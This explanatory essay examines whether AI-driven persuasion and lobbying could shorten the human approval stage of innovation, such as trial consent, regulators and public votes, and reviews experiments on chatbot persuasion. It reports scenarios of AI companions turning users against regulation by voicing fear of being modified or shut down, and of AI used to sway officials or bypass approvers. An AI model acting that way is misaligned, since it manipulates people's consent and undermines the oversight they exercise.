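# AI Persuasion and Lobbying as a Threat to Human Consent as a Brake on Innovation

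## Human approval as the slowest stage of innovation

Much innovation needs permission. A drug company may not give an experimental medicine to someone who has not agreed to take it, an energy company may not run a reactor without a licence, and a town can vote down a project that its residents do not want nearby. These permissions protect people from harm and give them a say over what others do to or around them, but they take time, sometimes years. Artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over more of the technical work of research. Many of the economists and AI researchers who have studied these delays have concluded that human approval will go on slowing the effects of AI after the technical work has become fast. A further worry is that when approval is holding up a project, its backers have a reason to use AI to influence the people who approve it, through persuasion, lobbying and publicity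 campaigns.

The *approval stage* of a project is the part that cannot go forward until a person or body says yes. Approval comes from individuals, officials or the public, and a refusal stops something different in each case.

### Individual consent, official authorisation and public approval

*Individual consent* is one person's permission for something that others will do to them. The usual example in research is the clinical trial, which tests a treatment on people. Researchers explain the study and its risks to each volunteer, who then agrees or declines and may withdraw later. One refusal has little effect because the researchers can look for another participant, but many refusals can stop the trial, which needs a minimum number of people to give a reliable answer. Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that final-stage trials of osteoporosis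 drugs typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 participants and follow them for three to five years.

*Official authorisation* is permission from a regulator, an ethics committee or another public body. In the United States, a company testing a new drug on humans for the first time typically has to satisfy two such bodies. It files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, and needs approval from an institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee. Each is a *veto point*, a person or body that can stop the project by refusing. Australia has fewer veto points, as most early trials there can start once an ethics committee approves them and the regulator is notified, though the regulator can still halt an unsafe study. Teslo says, based on informal interviews with industry leaders, that Australian sites begin dosing patients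 about twice as fast as American ones.

*Public approval* is collective consent, given by vote, by elected representatives or through lasting majority support. An early example comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory in 1976 for recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health had just issued national safety guidelines for such experiments, but the city council still voted for a moratorium. The riskier experiments waited about seven months while a panel of residents studied the question, and the council then let the work proceed under a local ordinance. Such a decision binds everyone in the community, including the scientists and residents who wanted the work to start at once.

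One project may need several kinds of approval. A clinical trial that has cleared the regulator and the ethics committee still has to recruit thousands of volunteers, and a hospital that wants to build a new laboratory for the trial may also have to win a planning vote.

### Amdahl's law and a ten-year project

A formula from computing shows how much the approval stage matters once AI speeds up everything else. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that a faster component helps a task only in proportion to the time the task spends on that component. Suppose one part of a task takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, while the rest stays as it was. The whole task then becomes faster by a factor of

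$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

As *s* grows without limit, *p/s* approaches zero and *S* approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a project takes ten years, with four years of technical work and six years of approval, so that *p* is 0.4. If AI makes the technical work 20 times faster, it takes 0.2 of a year, or about ten weeks, but approval still takes six years. The project now takes 6.2 years, which makes it 1.6 times faster. Even if the technical work took no time, the project would be only 10/6, or 1.67, times faster.

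| Technical work becomes | Technical years | Approval years | Total years | Speed-up | Approval as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no faster | 4 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 times faster | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 20 times faster | 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 | 1.61 | 97% |
| 200 times faster | 0.02 | 6 | 6.02 | 1.66 | 99.7% |
| instantaneous | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.67 | 100% |

Going from 20 to 200 times faster is a major technical achievement, but it saves the project only about nine weeks. Approval is now the *binding stage*, the slowest one remaining, and it limits how fast the whole project can go.

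The split of four years of technical work and six of approval is an assumption, and the result depends on it heavily. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the maximum speed-up at four times if a quarter of the work cannot be made faster and ten times if a tenth cannot. These limits do not depend on how capable the AI is. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same formula to hardware design, cautions that real work does not run strictly in sequence, so elapsed time depends on the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. For the ten-year project, such overlap reduces the possible speed-up. If two of the four technical years can run while the application is pending, the project takes eight years before any speed-up. Making the technical work 20 times faster brings it down to 6.1 years, a speed-up of only 1.3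 times.

Running more projects at once can get around the ceiling, up to a point. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which treats human thought as the part of AI-assisted work that does not speed up, cites Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl. Under this law, extra capacity can go into doing more work in the same time. A laboratory with AI could take twenty drug candidates forward instead of one. Each would still spend six years in the approval stage, but more would come out at the end. However, twenty candidates also need roughly twenty times as many volunteers and official reviews, so the queue will grow unless the agencies and the pool of willing people do too.

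A related pattern is the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Activities that do not become more productive take a growing share of total cost as everything around them gets cheaper, partly because they have to match the wages that faster-improving industries can pay. In the ten-year project, approval goes from 60 to 97 percent of the time with no added paperwork, and its share of the budget tends to rise for the same reason.

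Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and suggest that growth may ultimately depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Human approval fits that description well, though they were writing about the whole economy, and many other slow things fit it too.

### Who expects approval to slow AI down

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is the best-known statement of the view. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, partly because of safety. They looked at about 50 uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, and found that most still ran on simple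 statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check, and the failures can be bad. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from such evidence that there are already "extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks", which regulation often enforces. They cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on high-risk systems.

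They add that learning is limited because some knowledge can only come from experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy. They think societies probably will not allow such experiments to multiply quickly, and should not.

The sepsis case shows why a careful hospital would hesitate even without a regulator, so it supports a narrower claim than the one about regulation. Their argument combines caution, the time it takes to gather evidence, and the need for a permit. Narayanan still holds to the framework, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, he says that it applies unless there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by AI systems that improve themselves.

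People who expect much faster change also count human approval as an obstacle. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the benefits he hoped for from AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. He listed five limits on what such AI could do: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some problems, physical laws, and "constraints from humans". The last included legal requirements on clinical trials, the behaviour of governments and people's reluctance to change their habits. He thought that nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators had worked technically but lost much of their impact to "regulations or misplaced fears". He still predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Trials are slow, he argued, largely because most drugs barely work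 and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. He expected drugs that work very well to go through much faster, as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 did in nine months.

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on an economics blog, agreed with much of the essay but judged institutional and legal constraints "more binding than Dario does". Teslo later developed the point in detail, responding to an interview in which Amodei suggested that trials might eventually take one year. She separates the chance that a trial succeeds, which better drug design can raise, from the time the trial takes, which depends on recruitment, regulation and the human body. Her test case is osteoporosis, for which researchers have an unusually good animal model and final-stage trials succeed 83.7 percent of the time, against 57.8 percent across all diseases. If good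 candidates were enough, many companies would be developing drugs for it. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because a trial must continue until enough people have broken bones to show a difference, and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

Approval accounts for only part of the delay in this case. Much of the delay is biological, because fractures take time to occur whatever the regulator permits. But the regulator decides what counts as proof, and therefore how long a company must wait for biological results. Teslo notes that about 92 percent of FDA approvals in blood cancers accept a *surrogate endpoint*, an early biological marker that stands in for the outcome patients care about, compared with only about half in solid tumours. Getting bone density accepted as such a marker for osteoporosis took a 12-year effort. She attributes the delay to scattered data, weak funding and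 an opaque regulatory process, and considers the science itself to have been adequate already. The six approval years in the ten-year project are therefore best read as including both time spent deciding and time spent collecting the evidence that regulators demand.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated science, finds that patient safety, regulation, ethical oversight and liability limit the independence of AI systems in medicine more than technical skill does. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman complains of more routine delays, with legal agreements between universities and permissions to use protected genomic data each taking many months.

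AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. The disagreement is partly about what people will tolerate. Someone who expects users, firms and governments to adopt AI before anyone has formally approved it will expect a much shorter approval stage than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### Why the brake reassures some people and frustrates others

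People who worry about AI value a slow approval stage because it gives laws time to catch up, workers time to retrain, and somebody a chance to notice a dangerous product while it is still in testing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, grant that slowing change can give people valuable time to shape what a technology does. Some want to add brakes where none exist. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Amodei himself, in a later essay, proposed a speed limit on the use of AI to automate AI development.

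Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow, essential steps in an economy "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that Jones expects them to keep AI's contribution to growth modest for a decade or two, even with very rapid gains in capability. But Jones also warns that weak links may speed up the risks while they slow the benefits, since a chain fails when one link does. His example is a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An approval stage would not slow this criminal, because it only slows people who apply for approval.

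Much of the frustration among people who want faster innovation comes from slow approval, which delays drugs for patients and power stations for households. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a summary of the economist's essay, lists land-use rules, obstacles to energy projects and the cost of clinical trials as the bottlenecks on growth. It cites a rise in trial costs from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, most of which Dourado attributes to dysfunction in the industry. Teslo compares the situation to London's housing shortage, which persists even though builders have known how to build houses for centuries. Kapoor and colleagues have some sympathy with this view. They point to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they object to accepting a bottleneck without asking whether it can be eased, for example by making drug testing faster.

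Parts of the approval stage can plainly be shortened, although both the people reassured by its slowness and the people frustrated by it tend to treat its length as fixed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI which matches patients to trials could ease recruitment, and Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many human constraints over time. Matching software finds volunteers sooner but leaves the decision to them. AI could also try to influence the decision itself, with arguments tailored to the volunteer, the official or the voter. If that works, the six years in the example could be shortened in the same way as the four, and the brake that so many people are counting on may be much weaker than it looks.

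## The argument that AI can speed up approval

The argument that a project's backers can use AI to get permission sooner has four premises:

1. Approval is the binding stage of much innovation, or soon will be.
2. The people who give approval respond to arguments, pressure and money.
3. AI makes these kinds of influence cheaper or more effective.
4. Opponents who use the same tools do not cancel the gain.

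If all four premises are true, approval will speed up. The claim about the binding stage explains why someone would try to speed it up. The other three concern how they could do so, and may hold for one kind of approver but not another, because ten thousand trial volunteers, a drug regulator and a town meeting are very different audiences.

### How much time a faster yes would save

In the ten-year project, making the technical work 20 times faster cut the total to 6.2 years. If a campaign then halves the six-year approval stage, the total falls to 3.2 years, 3.1 times faster than the original ten. Before AI sped up the technical work, the same halving would have left four years of technical work and three of approval, making the project only 1.43 times faster.

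Both campaigns save exactly three years, but when a company runs one project after another, the saving adds more projects if technical work is fast. With slow technical work, halving approval time raises output from 1 project per decade to 1.43. With fast technical work, it raises output from 1.6 to 3.1, a gain about three and a half times as large. Persuasion therefore becomes more valuable as the other stages shrink, and a company with a very fast laboratory has reason to spend more on it.

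The strongest objection to treating approval as the binding stage is that much of it, as in the osteoporosis trials, is spent observing participants, which faster decisions would not shorten. Suppose that four of the six years go on observation and only two on recruiting participants and deciding. If every volunteer and official agreed instantly, the project would still take 4.2 years, a speed-up of 2.4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, supports both the view that human decisions are a bottleneck and the objection to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to hold back good decisions. They compare a century of technological change squeezed into a decade to a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. But they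 also expect progress to speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

A campaign might shorten the four years of observation, because the rule requiring them can be changed. If the regulator accepted an early biological marker and cut the observation to two years, and everyone else agreed at once, the project would take 2.2 years.

| Ten-year project | Technical work | Recruiting and deciding | Observing | Total years | Speed-up |
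|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Approval halved | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1.43 |
| Technical work 20 times faster | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Fast technical work, approval halved | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Fast technical work, instant agreement | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Fast technical work, instant agreement, rule changed | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

A campaign against the rule also appeals to its backers because one success speeds up every later project the rule covers, whereas persuading a single volunteer helps one trial a little. Changing the rule may also be right, as it arguably was for the blood cancers in which the FDA now routinely accepts early markers. And observation time can shrink without any campaign, through the more effective drugs that Amodei expects. A fall in approval times over the next few years would therefore not, by itself, be evidence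 that anyone was persuaded.

Persuasion can also save time by preventing refusals. Suppose that each application takes a time *T* and has a chance *p* of success, that the company applies again after every refusal, and that each attempt is independent of the last. The expected wait *W* is one application plus, with probability 1 − *p*, the whole wait over again:

$$W = T + (1-p)W, \quad \text{so} \quad W = \frac{T}{p}$$

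The two years of recruiting and deciding could therefore be the expected wait for a one-year procedure that has a 50 percent chance of approval and is repeated until it succeeds. Raising that chance to 75 percent would cut the expected wait to 1.33 years, saving eight months without officials reading any faster.

The formula fits recruitment best, because each volunteer decides separately. A trial that needs 10,000 people has to invite about 100,000 if one in ten agrees, and about 67,000 if 15 percent do. The formula fits public bodies less well. Applicants learn from a refusal and come back with a better proposal, which raises *p*, but a town that has voted no may vote no every time. If half of all towns always approve a project and the other half never do, a company's first application has an even chance of success, but after a refusal it does better to apply to a different town.

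### How far approvers respond to persuasion

People write application letters and hire lobbyists because approvers sometimes respond to them. The serious objection is that many approval procedures are designed to make approvers respond only to evidence. A drug reviewer, for example, checks whether the trial met the target the company declared beforehand, and a persuasive cover letter does not change the data.

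*Risks from AI persuasion*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, also gives an evolutionary reason to expect ordinary people to be hard to manipulate. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being easy to manipulate, so simple tricks that work on everyone should be rare. Barnes concludes that a short conversation with someone we do not trust should seldom change how we act on things that matter. As a rough check, she notes that only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, despite campaigns' efforts to persuade them.

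Both points leave room for persuasion to influence close decisions. A drug with a large, obvious benefit doesn't need a campaign, and a campaign can't help a drug that plainly harms people. But approving a drug that adds a few months of life and has serious side effects requires judgement, and the decision can depend on which considerations someone puts in front of the reviewer. The claim that approvers respond to persuasion is therefore most plausible for marginal proposals. If so, AI persuasion would do most to speed up the decisions in which an approver's caution is most useful.

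Unlike argument and pressure, donations and bribes do not become cheaper with AI, though AI can make a publicity budget go further by writing the material and researching the recipients. An AI company that grows rich has more to spend, as any other company would.

### What AI adds

Barnes expects AI to matter mainly because existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, but no campaign can supply every voter with an attentive friend. AI removes this bottleneck if people are willing to spend time talking to it, and many now are. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) cites figures showing that 63 percent of Britain's population had used ChatGPT or a competitor by May 2026.

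She described three systems that would count as persuasive and estimated how likely each was to become possible, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods:

- *A highly competent persuader.* It tells people at the outset that it may be lying to them. After talking to it for as long as they like, about half of them trust it more than their other sources of information for the next few days. Barnes put the chance at 15 percent.
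- *A companion.* About half of the people who try it form an emotional bond within some months, and it then affects their opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. She put the chance at 30 percent.
- *An assistant.* It is so reliable on everyday matters that about half of its users come to trust it on questions they cannot check, and let it filter their news. She gave this 30 percent too.

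Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", but she described more concretely how someone might train such a system. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid participants, who report their opinions afterwards so that the developers can reinforce whatever worked. She cautioned that what people say just after a conversation may differ from what they believe a month later, and that it is harder to collect data on whether they act differently.

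The main objection is that persuasion may have a ceiling, and that skilled humans may already be close to it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They argue that persuasion depends so much on chance that extra skill soon stops helping. AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason the ceiling should be at the human level. It argued that someone who had only met people from their own village could not have predicted someone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan. This is a good reason not to assume a low ceiling, but it provides no evidence that the ceiling is high. The two sides mostly disagree about how far general intelligence will go.

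The prediction is also too narrow for the argument, because it concerns only persuading people to act against their own interests, and approval often doesn't require this. A patient may benefit from joining a trial, and an official may lose nothing by deciding in March instead of June.

AI also does not have to beat the best human persuaders to change how long approval takes. If it only matched a good trial recruiter, at a tiny fraction of the cost, each of 100,000 potential volunteers could have an hour's patient conversation in their own language, which no trial could afford with human staff. The same system would add little with a five-member commission, because a company with billions at stake already sends its best people to talk to the members. Lower cost therefore matters most when there are many approvers, such as volunteers or voters. To make a difference with a small group, AI would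 have to be better than the people it replaces.

Officials also have limited time. If a thousand polished letters arrive instead of fifty, each gets less attention, and all of them may carry less weight because letters have become easy to write. Backers can get around this by using the software out of sight, for example to test which arguments work on similar people or to coach a human lobbyist before a meeting. The official then still hears from one person, but that person is better prepared.

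### When opponents have AI too

Many projects have opponents, and the opponents can buy the same tools. A simple model shows why this matters. Let *x* be the effective effort of the backers and *y* that of the opponents, where "effective" means the amount of work multiplied by how well it persuades. The chance of approval is the backers' share of the total:

$$p = \frac{x}{x+y}$$

With equal effort on both sides, *p* is 50 percent. If AI triples the effect of both campaigns, *p* becomes 3/(3 + 3), which is still 50 percent despite the extra spending. If it triples only the backers' effect, *p* becomes 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. This gives the eight-month saving calculated above for the ten-year project, in which the procedure for recruiting and deciding takes one year. If AI triples only the opponents' effect, *p* drops to 25 percent, the expected wait for that procedure rises to four years,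 and the whole project takes 8.2 years even with its very fast laboratory.

Which side gains more depends largely on what was holding each side back. Property developers could always afford planning consultants but residents often could not, so residents had more to gain when good legal writing became cheap. eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* describes Objector, a British service that charges £45 to produce planning objections that cite the relevant policies. Its founders call it a way to "level the playing field". Suppose a developer starts with nine times the effective effort of the residents, and so a 90 percent chance of approval. If AI makes the developer's campaign one and a half times as effective and the residents' campaign ten times as effective, the chance of approval falls to 57 percent.

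The numbers are invented, but both sides do use AI. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, reports that British developers use it to help draft planning statements, residents use it to generate objections, and local authorities use it to process cases.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Merit.** Effort is the only thing that counts in the formula, so a terrible project with a large budget beats an excellent one with a small budget. It also gives no answer at all when nobody campaigns, although officials decide uncontested applications every day.
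- **Diminishing returns.** The tenth leaflet through the door does less than the first. One way to allow for this is to use the square roots of *x* and *y*. A threefold gain for the backers then moves the chance from 50 percent to only 63 percent.
- **Several veto points.** A project that has to pass three independent bodies, each with an even chance of a yes, succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. Raising each chance to 75 percent gives 42 percent, a larger proportional gain than at any single body, but the project still fails more often than not.
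- **Delay.** The formula covers only whether the answer is yes, and takes no account of how long the answer takes.

The last omission is the strongest objection to the claim that opponents will not cancel the gain. Opponents can sometimes stop a project without winning, because a long enough delay can make it unaffordable. Longer objections and more of them give officials more to read, which increases *T* even if *p* stays the same. If both sides' campaigns became equally effective and the extra paperwork doubled the procedure from one year to two, AI would double the expected wait to four years without changing anybody's mind.

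There is some evidence that public bodies are already under this kind of strain. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, caused by AI agents that interact with it. Limiting how many requests each person can make helps when the number rises, but is unlikely to help when each request becomes longer and more complex. Dmytro Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news article about the study, reports that it covers 84 cases of possible flooding in 11 jurisdictions. Complaints to Britain's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and complaints to the American consumer finance regulator rose fivefold over the same period. In most of the 84 cases, numbers were roughly flat before 2022 and have been climbing faster since.

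The study does not claim that AI directly caused the rise, and complaints differ from applications for approval, so the figures are only suggestive. But Freedman gives a reason to expect the same in any procedure open to the public. Governments often make processes hard to use, sometimes deliberately, because the difficulty keeps demand down. Regulatory and legal routes depend on most potential users not bothering, and AI removes much of the effort that deters them. Officials may be able to keep up by using AI to sort and summarise submissions, but that would only restore the old pace.

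All of this applies to procedures in which anyone may object. Clinical trials are different, because the person explaining the study to a volunteer usually works for the people running it, and nobody is paid to argue against joining. If AI makes that explanation more persuasive, *x* rises while *y* stays close to zero. The premise that opponents will not cancel the gain is therefore strongest for individual consent and weakest for a contested building.

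### Persuading the approver and bypassing approval

Several writers have made parts of this argument, mostly in passing and for other purposes. They tend not to distinguish between persuading a slow approver to say yes and arranging things so that backers no longer need the approver. Persuasion changes the answer but keeps the procedure in place, so the official record looks normal. Bypassing the approver doesn't involve changing their opinion, so evidence that AI can change people's minds bears only on persuasion.

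Amodei's version of the argument is mainly about bypassing human constraints. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote that constraints fixed in the short run, including human ones, "may become more malleable to intelligence in the long run". His examples were AI that helps improve the clinical trial system, AI that helps create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, and science good enough to make human trials cheaper or less necessary. Reforming the trial system would involve some persuasion, because legislators and regulators would have to be convinced, but the other examples do not depend on changing any existing regulator's mind. Amodei added that all this should happen within ethical limits, and he did not suggest using AI to sway volunteers or officials.

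In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year or more. They judge regulation of AI "unlikely" to prevent such growth. The potential gains are so large, they argue, that governments and firms would have powerful incentives for "eliminating or bypassing any existing constraints". Rival states would also fear falling behind, and restrictions would become harder to enforce as better software made AI cheaper to train. Erdil and Besiroglu expect regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

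Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is England's attempt to keep other countries from getting the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. The law forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export certain machines, but from the 1780s to the 1840s workers left illegally and people smuggled out machines and blueprints. By the 1840s the bans seemed futile and Parliament repealed them. This suggests that evading an approver on a large enough scale can itself put pressure on the approver to give permission. But their argument rests on incentives and doesn't require AI to persuade anyone. They allow that regulation could delay the effects of AI, and that large, visible failures of AI systems might frighten people into stricter rules. Their argument concerns permission to build and use AI, and it applies only loosely to a new drug or a reactor, which is seldom worth as much to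 a government.

AI Futures Project gives a present-day example of users bypassing institutions. A hospital that wanted a sepsis prediction tool used to need meetings with stakeholders, an official decision and a large contract. Meanwhile, a study found that 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, in a way that had "mostly bypassed institutions". The group argues that the pace of adoption depends much more on the boldest users than on the most careful institutions. This argument is strong for general-purpose software, which a doctor can open on a phone, but much weaker for an unapproved medicine or a power station, which nobody can adopt quietly.

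The clearest descriptions of persuasion aimed at the approval stage come from Barnes and, more briefly, from AI Futures Project. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, set ten years ahead, companies that face unwelcome regulation use their companion chatbots to turn the public against it. Users feel sorry for an AI companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". Her central scenario is milder. The companies in the pessimistic scenario are also resisting a new rule, which is easier than obtaining a permit under an old one, because they succeed if the legislature does nothing.

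AI Futures Project writes that once AI laboratories have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, they could use it for "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". It does not explain how, and the claim depends on an AI so capable that most questions about its ability to persuade would already be settled. Its other suggestion does not require such capable AI. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and describes AI's influence on regulation as a potential feedback loop. An official who asks a chatbot whether an application looks sound lets AI affect the decision even if no company has run a lobbying campaign, and the applicant may never know.

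## How persuasive AI is in experiments

Researchers have tested the third premise of the argument, that AI makes influence cheaper or more effective, more directly than the others. Since the summer of 2024 they have run controlled experiments with more than 100,000 participants in total, most of whom talked to a chatbot by text about a political question. Nearly all were members of the public who were paid a little to take an online survey. They resemble the people who vote on a project more than the people who license one, so the results are a better guide to public approval than to official authorisation.

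### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the experiments follow the same steps:

1. Each participant reads a statement about a policy and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each participant at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. The treatment group talks to a chatbot that has instructions to argue for the statement. The control group has no persuasive conversation, or chats with an AI about something neutral.
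4. Everyone rates the statement again.

The percentage-point shift is the difference between the two groups' average agreement at the end:

$$\text{shift} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose both groups start at 45, the treatment group finishes at 57, and the control group finishes at 46. The treatment group rose 12 points, but the shift is 11 points because people's answers rose by a point even without persuasion. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

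An average shift of 11 points could mean that everyone warmed to the policy by 11 points, which would not turn a firm opponent into a supporter, or that one person in five moved by 55. It does not mean that 11 percent of people changed sides. Approval procedures count yeses and noes, so the most useful studies here also report how many people changed sides or what they did next.

### What a conversation does to opinions

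*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same AI. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

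In a paper published in Nature in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters before three national elections. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they paired about 2,300 people with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

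However, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, because participants came to like the other candidate more but their own no less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a test closer to the approval stage, in which Lin and colleagues ran the experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effects there reached double digits. Most people have firmer opinions about a presidential candidate than about an unfamiliar proposal, and proposals for a new reactor or laboratory are usually unfamiliar.

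### AI against human persuaders

As recently as early 2025, AI had no clear advantage over ordinary campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with human persuasion on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. It found no consistent difference, though human persuasion did slightly better when the three issues were pooled.

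Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and 19,145 participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They measured the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side. A 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four AI models raised it by 20.3 points on average, and even the weakest model beat the video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 points for AI and 5.9 for the human advertisement, although the researchers had to estimate the human figure from their earlier study because of a technical fault. The AI models had the advantage of length, since a typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, far more than an advocate can say in a minute.

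A fairer test compares AI with skilled people who have the same amount of time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, a website matched each participant live with a human or an AI, without telling them which, to discuss one of ten British policy proposals. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues themselves.

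| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

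The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The 4.1-point lead comes from the coaching experiment alone. Measured the same way, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching, so the gap narrowed by about a third. Some of that narrowing may be chance, because the debaters improved by only 1.0 point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

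Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerned persuading people to act against their own interests, because participants give up nothing by changing an opinion on a survey. The fourth experiment comes slightly closer to testing it. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus and AI by 21.3 percent. A pound is a small sacrifice,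 and fundraisers normally work face to face rather than by typing, but AI's effect was more than three times as large.

### Why AI came out ahead

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* measures the separate effects of several things that might make a chatbot persuasive, including the model's size, its instructions and its *post-training*, the extra training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. In one method, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. A second model, trained on past conversations, predicted how far each reply would change someone's opinion, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

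| Change | Added shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's training | 1.6 |
| Newer post-training of the same GPT-4o model by its developer | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, mostly commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of simply "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
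| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

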